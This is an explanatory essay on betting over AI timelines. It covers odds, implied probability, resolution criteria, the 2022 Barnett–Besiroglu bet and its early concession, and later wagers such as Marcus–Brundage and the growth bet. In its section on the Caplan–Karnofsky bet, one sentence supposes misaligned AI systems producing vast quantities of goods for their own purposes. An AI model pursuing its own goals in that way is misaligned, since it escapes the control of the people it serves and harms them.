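# Conceding bets on short AI timelines: how to update when a prediction looks likely to fail

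## What a bet on AI timelines is, and what it means to concede one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world. People with short timelines think very capable or dangerous AI is a few years away, while people with long timelines think it is decades away. The two camps sometimes bet money on who is right. Such bets run for years, and one side often sees long before the deadline that it will probably lose. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study trends in AI, offered a bet against short timelines in April 2022. Each conceded in 2023, although the terms ran to 2026 in one version and 2030 in the other. A bettor who expects to lose has to decide whether to pay early or wait, and what to learn from the loss.

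A timeline means little unless it specifies the event being predicted. Barnett later added two median dates below the text of his 2022 offer with Besiroglu, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. He gave 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams and 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition, meaning that he thought each was as likely as not to have happened by that date. People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for both, but the second is closer to what many writers mean by transformative AI, which changes the economy or human life on the scale of the industrial revolution.

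Opinion on AI timelines also changes quickly. Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, how short timelines became widely accepted in the field in early 2025 and lost support in the second half of the year. The charity's later written version, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, also covers early 2026, when many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI.

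A bet commits people to a specific view. On LessWrong, an online forum whose members often bet, the usual argument is that someone who hears a bet offered should either take it, expecting to make money, or change their belief until the bet no longer looks profitable. The forum allows exceptions, such as doubt that the other side will pay. People also give other reasons for betting: drafting the terms makes both sides say precisely what they expect to see, the stake means that whoever is wrong loses money, and the published terms leave a record that neither side can quietly soften later. How well a bet tests belief is disputed.

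### Stakes, odds and implied probability

Each side puts up a stake. The winner takes both stakes, which together make the pot, and the ratio between the stakes is the odds. In the version of the 2022 bet that ran to 2030, Barnett and Besiroglu risked $500 against $1,500, so the pot was $2,000 and the odds were 3:1 in their favour.

Suppose the side that risks $500 has a chance *p* of winning. Averaged over many such bets, it gains $1,500 × *p* and loses $500 × (1 − *p*). These amounts are equal when *p* is 500/2,000, or 25%. This break-even chance, which is the bettor's stake divided by the pot, is called the bet's implied probability. For the side that risks $1,500, it is 75%. A bettor on the $500 side who thinks the chance of winning is 40% should expect to make $300, and one who thinks it is 10% should expect to lose $300.

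So a person can sensibly take a bet that they expect to lose. When Barnett took the 2030 bet, he wrote that he thought he had more than a 50% chance of losing, and that he was taking it because its expected value was positive. The terms of a bet also reveal less than a plain forecast would. If someone takes the $500 side, an onlooker can infer that they thought their chance of winning was above 25%, but not whether they thought it was 30% or 90%.

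This arithmetic holds only if a dollar is worth the same whoever wins and whenever the money changes hands. In bets on AI that is often untrue, because a person who expects catastrophe has no use for winnings that arrive after it. A prepaid bet avoids this problem. The side that doubts catastrophe pays first, and the other side repays the money with a premium if no catastrophe comes. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will soon end the world. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan regarded it as mainly a bet on interest rates. At a real rate of 5.5% a year, he could have doubled his $100 by 2030 without betting.

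### Resolution criteria and proxies

A bet's resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide who has won. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, describes them as "akin to a legal contract" and considers a question good if readers can agree, before and after the event, whether the outcome meets the terms. Even a bet on an everyday subject can fail that test. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, as the date approached it was unclear what counted as "regularly", as selling, or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide.

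A bet about "dangerous AI" is much harder to settle than one about a "restaurant". Two honest people can look at the same system and disagree about whether it is dangerous, and if the danger is severe enough, nobody may survive to collect. So the parties nearly always agree on a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for the claim in dispute.

Caplan's later bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, went through this conversion. Karnofsky believed things would get "extremely crazy (due to AI)", and Caplan dismissed his own first summary of their disagreement as "vague poetry". Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the terms they signed, which concern gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if in any year up to the end of 2044 real output is at least four times that of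 2024, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky's implied probability is therefore 1,000/6,000, about 17%. The winning condition doesn't mention AI, so Karnofsky would also win if a war halved world output.

Barnett and Besiroglu relied mostly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems. Barnett's reason was that these were fairly neutral between rival views of takeoff, the passage from capable AI to AI that reshapes the world. Even someone who expects almost no economic effect until the last moment will expect high test scores beforehand. The reason is sensible, but Barnett himself wrote that doing well on benchmarks is far from having a large economic effect. A very powerful AI might also fail some tests. One of the seven events in the offer was a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes, and a commenter objected that an AI might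 rule every country on earth without being able to do that.

Economic statistics sit closer to what people care about, and they have their own trouble. In 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, a sceptic about AI, offered a wager that the American economy would still look roughly normal on 14 February 2029. His conditions, as reproduced by zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, include:

- unemployment no higher than 18%;
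- inflation-adjusted output between 30% below and 35% above its level of February 2026;
- no single occupational category in the official statistics losing half its jobs.

All of the bet's conditions must hold for deBoer to win. The economist Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gave him about a 60% chance but thought the jobs condition was rash, because a fall from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 in some tiny sub-category might lose him the bet. His opponent would then win on a technicality, because of how the criteria were worded, even though deBoer was right about the disputed claim.

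Tighter wording alone does not solve this problem. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of GJ Open, a public forecasting site, acknowledges a tension between a question's specificity and its relevance, because one or two well-defined scenarios can miss the way the important event actually happens. A commenter's example in the discussion under the essay *Broad Timelines* is that perhaps 1% of today's fully remote jobs will stay with humans for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships. A criterion that required AI to take over every job would then never be met, however capable the AI. The essay defends a looser definition on the grounds that something "measurable and uncontroversial" is not necessarily the best thing to forecast. That may be right for a forecast, but two people with money at stake and different views of the world usually need the measurable version.

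### Four ways a bet can end

A bet ordinarily ends in resolution, when an event meets the criteria or the deadline passes without one, and the loser pays. Caplan and Karnofsky agreed that the loser would pay and publicly concede within three months of the outcome becoming unambiguous. Conceding at that stage is only a courtesy, since the bet is already over.

A bettor who concedes early pays the full stake before the criteria have been met or the deadline has passed, and so gives up any remaining chance of winning. This also happens outside AI. The investor Warren Buffett bet that an index fund tracking the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* lists the bet's full title, which gives the end date as 31 December 2017, and notes that his opponent, Ted Seides, conceded in May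 of that year. Only seven of the 120 months remained, so little could still have changed. Barnett took a larger step by conceding almost three years before the earlier of his two deadlines.

In an early settlement, the two sides end the bet before it resolves, for a partial payment that both accept. Agreeing on the sum is difficult. In late March 2022, about two weeks before the offer, Tamay Besiroglu proposed a procedure for this, which the offer included as an option. Under the procedure, described in *Tamay's Shortform* (Besiroglu, 2022), the two bettors wait a fixed period, say five years, and then each privately tells an intermediary what odds they now give. Either may then leave the bet. The payout depends on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the original odds.

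Suppose two people bet $100 each at even odds, so each starts with an implied 50% chance of winning. If they later report the first bettor's chance as 70% and 50%, the average is 60%, a fifth of the way from 50% to certainty. Under the simplest version of the rule, the first bettor collects $20, a fifth of the other's stake. This is also the bet's expected value to the first bettor at a 60% chance of winning. To discourage false reports, each must accept further bets at odds based on the probability they reported.

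MichaelStJules, a commenter on the proposal, pointed out a weakness in it. If the two bettors had believed 90% and 45% all along, the average would be 67.5%, and the first bettor would collect $35 even though neither had changed their mind.

Voiding a bet cancels its stakes. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls a question when the facts are clear but events have overturned one of its key assumptions. GJ Open may declare a question void when there is substantial controversy over its outcome. Private bettors have no platform to make these decisions, so they must write their own voiding clause. Caplan and Karnofsky agreed that the monetary stakes are void if either of them dies or becomes incapacitated, but that named adjudicators will still declare an official winner.

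A clause that voids a bet needs resolution criteria as much as the bet does. One person who wanted to take the 2030 version of the 2022 bet asked for a clause that would void it if there was evidence of a deliberate or coordinated slowdown by the major AI laboratories. Another commenter asked whether OpenAI had already triggered such a clause, because it had held back GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, for months of evaluation before release. The person who replied was not sure.

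### The two directions of failure

In most timeline bets, one side bets that an event will happen by a certain date, and the other bets that it will not. The short-timelines bettor can win on any day of the bet, while the long-timelines bettor can win only at the deadline.

Caplan ran into the first kind of trouble suddenly. He had given ChatGPT one of his economics midterms and graded its answers a D. He also thought that at least 95% of technologies overpromise and underdeliver, so he bet Barnett that AI would not master his exams by 30 January 2029. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet*, an AI of Barnett's choosing takes Caplan's six most recent midterms once each, Caplan grades them as he would a student's, and Barnett wins if the AI gets A's on at least five.

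Three months later a reader ran the original exam through GPT-4, and it scored 73 out of 100, an A and what would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B within three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. He did not concede, because one exam did not meet the bet's threshold of five out of six. But he had lost most of his chance of winning after a single result, with nearly six years left, and he put what remained at 10–15%, "via luck".

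When the predicted event fails to arrive, a short-timelines bettor's chance of winning falls gradually, with no comparable event to mark the loss. Suppose a bettor gives a 50% chance that an event will happen within eight years, and thinks it has the same chance of happening in each year if it hasn't happened already. After four years without the event, the chance that it will still happen in time is 29%. With one year left, it is about 8%. Yudkowsky's side of the prepaid bet works this way. Each year the world survives brings the $200 payment closer, but no single day before 2030 settles the bet.

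The two camps also want different things from a concession. In the LessWrong question *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, a poster with short timelines reverses the usual direction of payment by offering money now to someone with longer timelines. In return, that person promises that if they later come to agree, they will publicly admit the poster was right and give the poster a platform. An acknowledgement that arrives while it can still influence others may be worth more than the stake to someone who thinks little time is left. The flaw, as the poster points out, is that the person who owes the admission also decides whether it is due.

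### What a bettor has to decide

When a bet on short or long AI timelines starts to go badly, the bettor has to judge how likely they are to lose, whether to concede now, and what they should now believe. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Caplan thought he would very probably lose but chose to continue the bet. A bettor may also be nearly certain to lose because the bet's proxy for transformative AI turned out to be easy, and have little reason to change their mind about transformative AI itself.

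The last question is about the forecaster as well as AI, and two standard ideas apply to the forecaster. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many things a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one lost bet can hardly show that someone is poorly calibrated.

The Brier score goes back to a paper on weather forecasts by Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the forecasts; lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (GJ Open adds up the squared differences for "yes" and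 "no", which doubles every figure, so scores from different sites need checking before anyone compares them.)

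## The 2022 bet by Barnett and Besiroglu, from offer to concession

### The alarm and the reply

The bet began as a reply to a LessWrong post. In the first days of April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a very large language model, and other AI results appeared the same week. A forum member who had been following the news then published *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The poster gave more than a 30% chance that the world was already in a "crunch-time", with three to seven years left before AI systems became extremely dangerous. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and talent to where they do the most good. Many of its members work on AI risk. The poster wanted its leaders to get people advocating among AI experts for limits on the use of computing power. *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), a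 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, soon quoted the claim.

Barnett and Besiroglu answered on 9 April. They thought the claim was strongly overstated and worried that it would push the movement's leaders to act hastily, so they offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. The next day the poster retracted the call for an alarm, calling it rash, and apologised, but kept the probability, so the two sides still disagreed about dates.

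The pair listed seven events and bet that no more than one of them would happen. They offered even odds on a deadline of 1 January 2026, and 3:1 in their own favour on a deadline of 1 January 2030. Some readers doubted that these terms contradicted the post. To take the even-odds bet, a person needs to think it at least 50% likely that two or more of the events will happen, and to take the other, at least 75% likely. The poster had claimed a little over 30% for something much more drastic. Barnett replied that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who put 30% on extremely dangerous systems ought to put far more on a good mathematics score and a robot that can do the dishes. His critic agreed that the number should be higher but saw no reason it had to reach 70%.

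That dispute depends on how someone expects dangerous AI to arrive. In the discussion, the poster described a system that is extremely good at software engineering but understands the physical world hardly better than AI did in 2022. Such a system might never drive a car well. The poster thought only two of the seven events, the MMLU and APPS scores, were likely in the world the post had imagined. The two mathematics conditions also seemed plausible, but the poster knew less about them.

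### The seven conditions

| Condition | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Accuracy above 80% in every subject |
| A very large training run | More than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or computing worth $1bn at cloud prices, to train one model (self-driving projects excluded) |
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | Accuracy above 90% without a calculator or the ability to run code |
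| APPS, a set of programming problems | Accuracy above 80% on the competition-level problems, counting only the model's first answer, which must pass every test case |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | A gold medal, on questions clearly absent from the training data |
| Household robot | Washes dishes, takes them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them, in under 120% of the average human time and with an error rate below 1% |
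| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, including mistakes that a human driver stepped in to prevent |

The detailed terms mostly rely on published evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu required a public document for each of the three benchmarks and excluded any result where the training data contained test questions. For the robot, they ruled out videos that give no malfunction rate. For the training run, they planned to estimate the number of operations and price them at the lowest current rate among Google, Microsoft and Amazon, in 2022 dollars. They also offered to run the bet as a series of two-year contracts.

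Two people took the bet. Tomás B. put up $500 against the pair's $500 on the 2026 terms, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against another $500 on the 2030 terms. Helm-Burger had first asked for double those stakes, but the pair had capped their own risk at $1,000 and split it between the two takers. He wrote that he wanted to show he took his beliefs seriously, and that he was betting on "frightening progress" towards runaway AI rather than on its arrival. Many people on the forum professed short timelines, and Barnett later said he was surprised that so few took the bet, since anyone familiar with the benchmarks could probably have noticed that his side's predictions were poor.

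### Barnett's odds after Minerva

When Barnett took the 2030 bet, he thought he would probably lose but that the odds made it profitable on average. This implies that he put his chance of winning between 25% and 50%.

At the end of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model for mathematical and scientific problems. It scored just over 50% on MATH, where the previous best had been 6.9%. Barnett cut his estimated chances of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. Those figures matched the probabilities implied by the odds, so less than three months after he made the offer, his side of both bets had an expected value of zero by his own estimates.

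He was more troubled by the reason, which was that he had relied on other people's statements about how hard MATH was, including those of the researchers who built it. Two days before he posted his new estimates, he downloaded the problems and read them himself. Many required only a formula and some substitution, and the calculation program Wolfram Alpha could already do some of them. The earlier record of 6.9% also turned out to mean little, because it came from a version of GPT-2, a small model by 2022 standards, and nobody on that project had fine-tuned anything larger. Part of the apparently sudden leap from 6.9% to 50% was ability that existing models already had but nobody had measured.

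Barnett concluded mainly that MATH was easy, rather than that language models had become good at mathematics, and he moved his median date for AGI by only a few years. One of his opponents thought he should have moved it more. The opponent argued that if models already had the ability when the bet began, Barnett had underestimated the AI of April 2022, and someone who underestimates current systems should expect future ones sooner. The opponent offered a second bet at the same odds, replacing MATH with a test Barnett considered fairer. Barnett declined, saying that his mistake had been carelessness and that he did not want to do the research needed to find a good replacement.

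He also admitted to some sloppy drafting, such as the clause on inflation, and wrote that "making a good timelines bet is really, really hard". He worried that people would use a loss to say he had been deeply wrong, and he wanted it on record that he had never put a very high probability on winning.

By the end of the year, Barnett had changed his view of both AI and the bet. In a note dated 4 November 2022 at the top of the offer, he says he now thinks he will probably lose, and links to his post *Updating my AI timelines* (2022). The note's date must be wrong, at least for the link, because the post discusses his experience with ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not release until 30 November, and the forum dates the post 5 December. Barnett probably wrote November when he meant December.

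### What Barnett found when he checked the milestones

In March 2023 Barnett posted a retrospective on each of the seven conditions in the comments under the offer. He now thought the bet had been bad even for someone with medium or long timelines, and he found poor reasoning behind almost every condition.

Barnett's main oversight on MMLU was not looking at the trend, which pointed to scores above 90% within a few years. He had also misremembered the score a model gets by guessing as 20%, when it is 25% because each question has four options. The second mistake hardly matters. To reach 80%, a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer needs to know about 73% of the answers if the guessing score is 25%, and 75% if it is 20%. A commenter thought Barnett was now making the test sound too easy, because ordinary people score only about 35% on it and GPT-3, the leading model of 2020,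 scored about 45%.

The same was true of the training run. The computing power used to train the largest models had been doubling about every six months. Another three and a half years at that rate would bring seven doublings, a factor of 128. PaLM took roughly 2.5 × 10^24 operations, so the trend led to about 3 × 10^26 by the end of 2025. That is thousands of times short of 10^30, so Barnett and Besiroglu were never likely to lose on that half of the condition. They were more likely to lose on the alternative, a training run that would cost $1bn at cloud prices. Barnett calculated in 2023 that the pair would "lose this prediction easily" if the trend held.

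He now estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed no real mathematical insight, so a model could score above 90% with basic competence at the rest. He had also missed a flaw in APPS that Google's DeepMind described in its paper on AlphaCode, a program-writing system. Incorrect code could pass all the test cases, which makes a high score easier to get than the strict wording suggests.

He had relied on Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had competed in the IMO, to judge how hard a gold medal was, and he now suspected that Christiano had exaggerated the difficulty. He didn't know what he had been thinking with the Tesla condition. He had wanted it to require roughly human-level driving, but most people drive far more than 100,000 miles in their lives. Only the robot condition still seemed right to him.

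He was probably too hard on himself about Tesla. The terms count every gross traffic violation and every failure to reach the destination as a major mistake, and a commenter had already asked whether most humans would manage 100,000 miles without a risky blunder. The rest of the criticism in his retrospective is fair, and the checks he describes were easy. He could have read some of the MATH problems in an afternoon and extended the compute trend with only published figures and a calculator.

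Barnett gave a shorter diagnosis on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market on the bet's outcome. He thought the pair would very probably lose unless something odd happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on the benchmarks. He blamed timelines that were "simply too long" and a failure to think carefully about the milestones. The retrospective is mostly about the second mistake, which someone with good timelines could also have made.

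### Two concessions, nine months apart

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and people immediately began claiming victory over Barnett. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, and a commenter said this met one of the bet's conditions. Barnett asked whether OpenAI had published the score for each subject, because the terms required more than 80% in all of them. Someone else brought up a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer. Barnett answered that the condition concerned the cost of a single training run, not the cost of the machine. He was right about the wording both times, but he wrote that he was thinking of paying early because he did not look forward to "years of people declaring victory early".

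On 16 March Barnett conceded. He thought it clear that he would lose "with high probability", though he did not think he had lost yet. He expected any win to be on a technicality, which wouldn't interest him. He also preferred to settle without delay, and he asked both opponents how they wanted to receive the money. He added that he was not asking Besiroglu to do the same.

At that point nobody had shown that any of the seven events had occurred, so Barnett was conceding based on a forecast. Other forecasts from the time show how easy it was to overshoot. One commenter thought a laboratory would almost certainly complete a $1bn training run by the end of 2023, because OpenAI and Google were racing each other. Barnett called this overconfident, even though he had just conceded.

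Helm-Burger accepted but wanted to keep the option of reversing the decision and the payment "should the world turn out unexpectedly in our favor". He evidently meant humanity's favor, since slower progress would have been good news to him but would also have made him lose the bet. He did not specify who would judge this or whether the seven conditions would still decide it. His offer to reverse the concession was generous, but it depended on his goodwill. He said he would spend the winnings on equipment for his AI safety research.

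Besiroglu did not concede until 23 December 2023. A one-line update to the original offer records his concession but gives no reasons. Helm-Burger later confirmed that both men had paid him.

### The position on 1 January 2026

The pair would lose if two or more of the events occurred. By the original deadline, two had occurred on any ordinary reading of the terms.

The MATH condition was met in May 2024, fourteen months after Barnett conceded, when Google reported that a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics had scored 91.1% without running code. OpenAI reported 94.8% for its o1 model that September. A bettor could have objected that the models had seen the test problems in training, which the terms forbid. A commenter pointed to a 2024 paper in which models did worse on MATH problems after the numbers were changed. Others were not convinced, since changing the numbers can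 make a problem harder for anybody, and the researchers had not tested people on the altered versions. On a newly written set of simpler problems, the GPT and Claude models showed very little sign of having memorised the originals. The objection would have been worth raising, but it was a weak basis for contesting the bet.

The IMO gold came in July 2025. Barnett and Besiroglu had borrowed their criteria from Christiano, who had a running disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether AI would win gold by 2025. A second market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, records the terms of that disagreement. The AI must be built before the contest and work under time limits like those for human contestants. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had solved five of the six problems within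 the normal time. The problems were new, so the models could not have trained on them. OpenAI had former medallists mark its answers, while the contest's own coordinators marked DeepMind's, so DeepMind's result is safer to cite.

Both models scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cut-off for gold that year. If each had scored one point less, the 2026 bet would have depended on conditions that honest people could disagree about.

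The MMLU condition is the oddest of these. Average scores had long been far above 80%, but the terms require 80% in each of the 57 subjects, and some of the questions are faulty. Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. If the official answer is wrong for more than a fifth of a subject's questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores below 80%. A model could still pass by learning the wrong answers from a leaked copy of the test, but the terms exclude that as cheating. So this condition may have been nearly impossible to meet without cheating, however capable the models became, and neither side seems to have noticed this when they agreed to it.

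The APPS condition raises the problem Barnett had mentioned on Manifold. By late 2025 the best models were solving contest problems at the level of top human programmers, and they would very probably have passed 80% on APPS. But the terms require a public document reporting a score on APPS itself, and the leading laboratories had moved on to newer coding tests, so it is debatable whether the condition was met as written.

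Whether the training-run condition was met depends on prices. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. This is close to the old trend and a two-thousandth of 10^30. On Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, the training would take about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $1.05bn at $3 an hour. Adjusting for inflation since 2022 brings the cost slightly below the $1bn threshold, but assuming somewhat lower efficiency brings it back above, so the two sides could have argued for months over the result.

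People who looked back at the bet in 2025 counted the benchmark and mathematics conditions as met, but the two conditions that involve physical machines had not been met. Robotics companies had published impressive videos of household tasks, but under the terms a video doesn't count as proof without a malfunction rate. Tesla publishes crash figures for cars with a human supervising, and these leave out the mistakes that the human prevented, which the terms count. Barnett had been right about the robot, the item he still defended in 2023.

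The concession was therefore correct under the bet's terms, with MATH and the IMO as the two events. Barnett paid 28 months before the deciding event, which came less than six months before the deadline. The two mathematics conditions were clearly met, although the original poster had been less sure of them. It is still arguable whether the conditions the poster had favoured, MMLU and APPS, were met.

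By then, the result probably surprised few people who had followed the bet. In February 2025, after AI had met the MATH condition but before it had won IMO gold, traders on Manifold gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 2% chance of winning the 2030 one. This was a small play-money market, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

The later deadline didn't help the pair, because both bets use the same list and an event that has happened stays on the count. The results that decided the 2026 bet therefore decided the 2030 bet too. As of late 2026, neither a robot that reliably puts away the dishes nor a slowdown in AI lasting until the end of the decade would change the outcome. Helm-Burger kept the right to return the money if the world turned out otherwise, but under the written conditions he has no reason to do so.

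## Writing a bet whose loss will be informative

Barnett and Besiroglu lost their bet on a mathematics benchmark and an olympiad medal. Barnett thought he had misjudged a test, while one of his opponents thought Barnett had misjudged AI. Either mistake could have led to the loss, so there was no way to tell from the loss alone who was right.

A loss is informative when it was unlikely on the loser's view and likely on the winner's. How informative it is depends mostly on the event and odds that the drafters of the bet choose. They also need to consider payment and how either side can withdraw, because onlookers learn little about AI from a bet that ends in a dispute over its terms.

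### The proxy

Benchmark results come early, and anyone can check them. But the 2022 list included one test that was easier than its reputation suggested, another with too many wrong answers in its key, and a third that the laboratories lost interest in. Working through a sample of the questions would have exposed the first two problems. The third is harder to guard against, because nobody drafting a bet knows which tests the laboratories will still report four years later.

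Two later bets do without benchmarks. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. The terms appear in an announcement by Marcus and Brundage, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The tasks are:

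- follow a new film, and explain its plot and characters without inventing anything;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without made-up facts;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
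- write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction;
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries;
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. Marcus had proposed most of these tests in earlier essays. The two men left out his physical tests, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the result to depend on robot hardware. A panel of judges that both men must accept will decide the outcome.

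The judges decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, with suggested limits of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can count even if no company has attempted it or published a score. This wording would have handled the abandoned coding test of 2022, but it means the judges may have to estimate the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

The threshold is a bigger weakness. Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks, and three of them are the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel items, so he can't win without at least one achievement that very few humans manage. A reader of the announcement thought these items went beyond what he would expect of AGI, and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. If Brundage loses with seven tasks done, he may have been roughly right about the arrival of very capable AI and wrong only about literature, whereas a loss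 with two done would mean he was wrong about nearly everything. The bet pays the same in both cases, so the judges should publish the number of tasks done along with the verdict.

The economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill took the opposite approach in August 2026 and tied their bet to a single official number. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which they worked out publicly on X over about two days. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's side staked $240,000.

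Several clauses, including the reference to a previous peak, each answer an objection that one party raised during those two days. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 in a deep recession and returned to 100 the next year, growth that year would be almost 18%, though people would be no richer on average than before the recession. The terms compare the new figure with the old peak of 100, so the recovery counts as zero growth.

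| Possible dispute | Marcus and Brundage | Growth bet |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has measured the result | Judges ask what is feasible at modest cost | The US government publishes the figure every quarter |
| The result is borderline | Judges may take months and consult anyone | Between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate |
| Someone reaches the target in an artificial way | Ten completely separate systems do not count | Only humans count as population, even if official statistics some day include AI systems |
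| The facts change after settlement | No provision | Later revisions do not reopen the bet |
| The measure fails altogether | Judges have broad discretion | A neutral arbiter decides |

The growth bet will almost certainly produce a clear winner, but it is less certain that the winner will have been right about AI. If output per person grew 14% a year for seven years, it would reach two and a half times its starting level, and the fast-growth side would still lose. The criterion also doesn't depend on what causes the growth, although it is hard to think of a cause other than AI or mobilisation for a major war. A bettor who fears that AI will soon be dangerous has no particular reason to expect the danger to show up first in national accounts.

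Drafters can loosen an economic measure to include such cases, but then someone has to apply judgment again. The bet between Caplan and Karnofsky concerns world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan agrees to count strange production that statisticians might miss. Karnofsky had in mind, for example, misaligned AI systems that make huge quantities of things for their own purposes, perhaps in space. The growth bet counts only goods included in the official American series. Karnofsky gets a measure closer to what he believes, but he has to trust his opponent to decide whether it is "plausible" that output crossed the threshold.

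Wording that relies on judgment also makes a bet hard to follow while it runs. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted the forecast as correct and wrote that no system had solved more than four "(or maybe any)". That puts the score anywhere from zero to four in a bet that needs eight, and it is one party's own tally of systems that newer ones have since replaced. By June 2026 the published terms showed neither a result nor a concession. Around the same time, Marcus (2026) repeated in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that AGI would not arrive this decade. The only outside estimate comes from a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, in which 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83%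 chance.

Even careful drafters find mistakes after signing. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the proof-translation task, which as first written covered arbitrary proofs from the literature. After he discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to proofs that rest on results already in computer-checked libraries, or that need only a limited number of extra pages beyond those results. They have not yet set that limit. An AI now has to translate 20 papers out of 20. The change made Brundage's side easier, and Marcus accepted it, but with less goodwill it could have ended the bet.

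### The odds

If someone offers a bet to test a claim, a person who believes the claim should have to either accept the bet or admit to an inconsistency. The 2022 offer did not meet this standard, because the claim gave a probability of just over 30%, while the bet's terms required a probability of 50% or 75% for a weaker event.

Barnett's defence, that the milestones had to be much likelier than dangerous AI, is easier to judge with numbers. Call dangerous AI *A* and the milestones in the bet *B*, and assume for the moment that *A* cannot happen without *B*. Then

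P(*B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B* if not *A*) × (1 − P(*A*)).

With P(*A*) at 30%, P(*B*) reaches 50% only if *B* has at least a 29% chance in the futures where *A* does not happen. For P(*B*) to reach 75%, that chance must be at least 64%. A person could believe the original claim, put that chance at 40%, and decline the 2030 terms without contradiction. Barnett may well have been right that the sensible figure was higher, but that is a separate opinion about benchmarks, which the post he was answering had not expressed.

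The dates weakened the connection further. Three to seven years from April 2022 is April 2025 to April 2029, but the even-odds bet ended on 1 January 2026, so it covered only the first nine months of that period. The assumption that *A* requires *B* was also doubtful, since the poster had imagined a dangerous AI that could not drive or wash dishes. Without that assumption, P(*B*) could be even lower than 30%.

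One critic commenting on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer said he would have preferred odds that matched the claim. At 30%, the believer would stake $300 against $700. Anyone who thinks the chance is above 30% expects to profit from that bet, as long as the winnings will be worth having. If the claim itself is unsuitable for a bet and the parties need a proxy, each should first give a probability for the proxy. They can then set the odds between the two numbers. If the numbers are nearly equal, the parties agree about the proxy, and its outcome will not help settle their argument.

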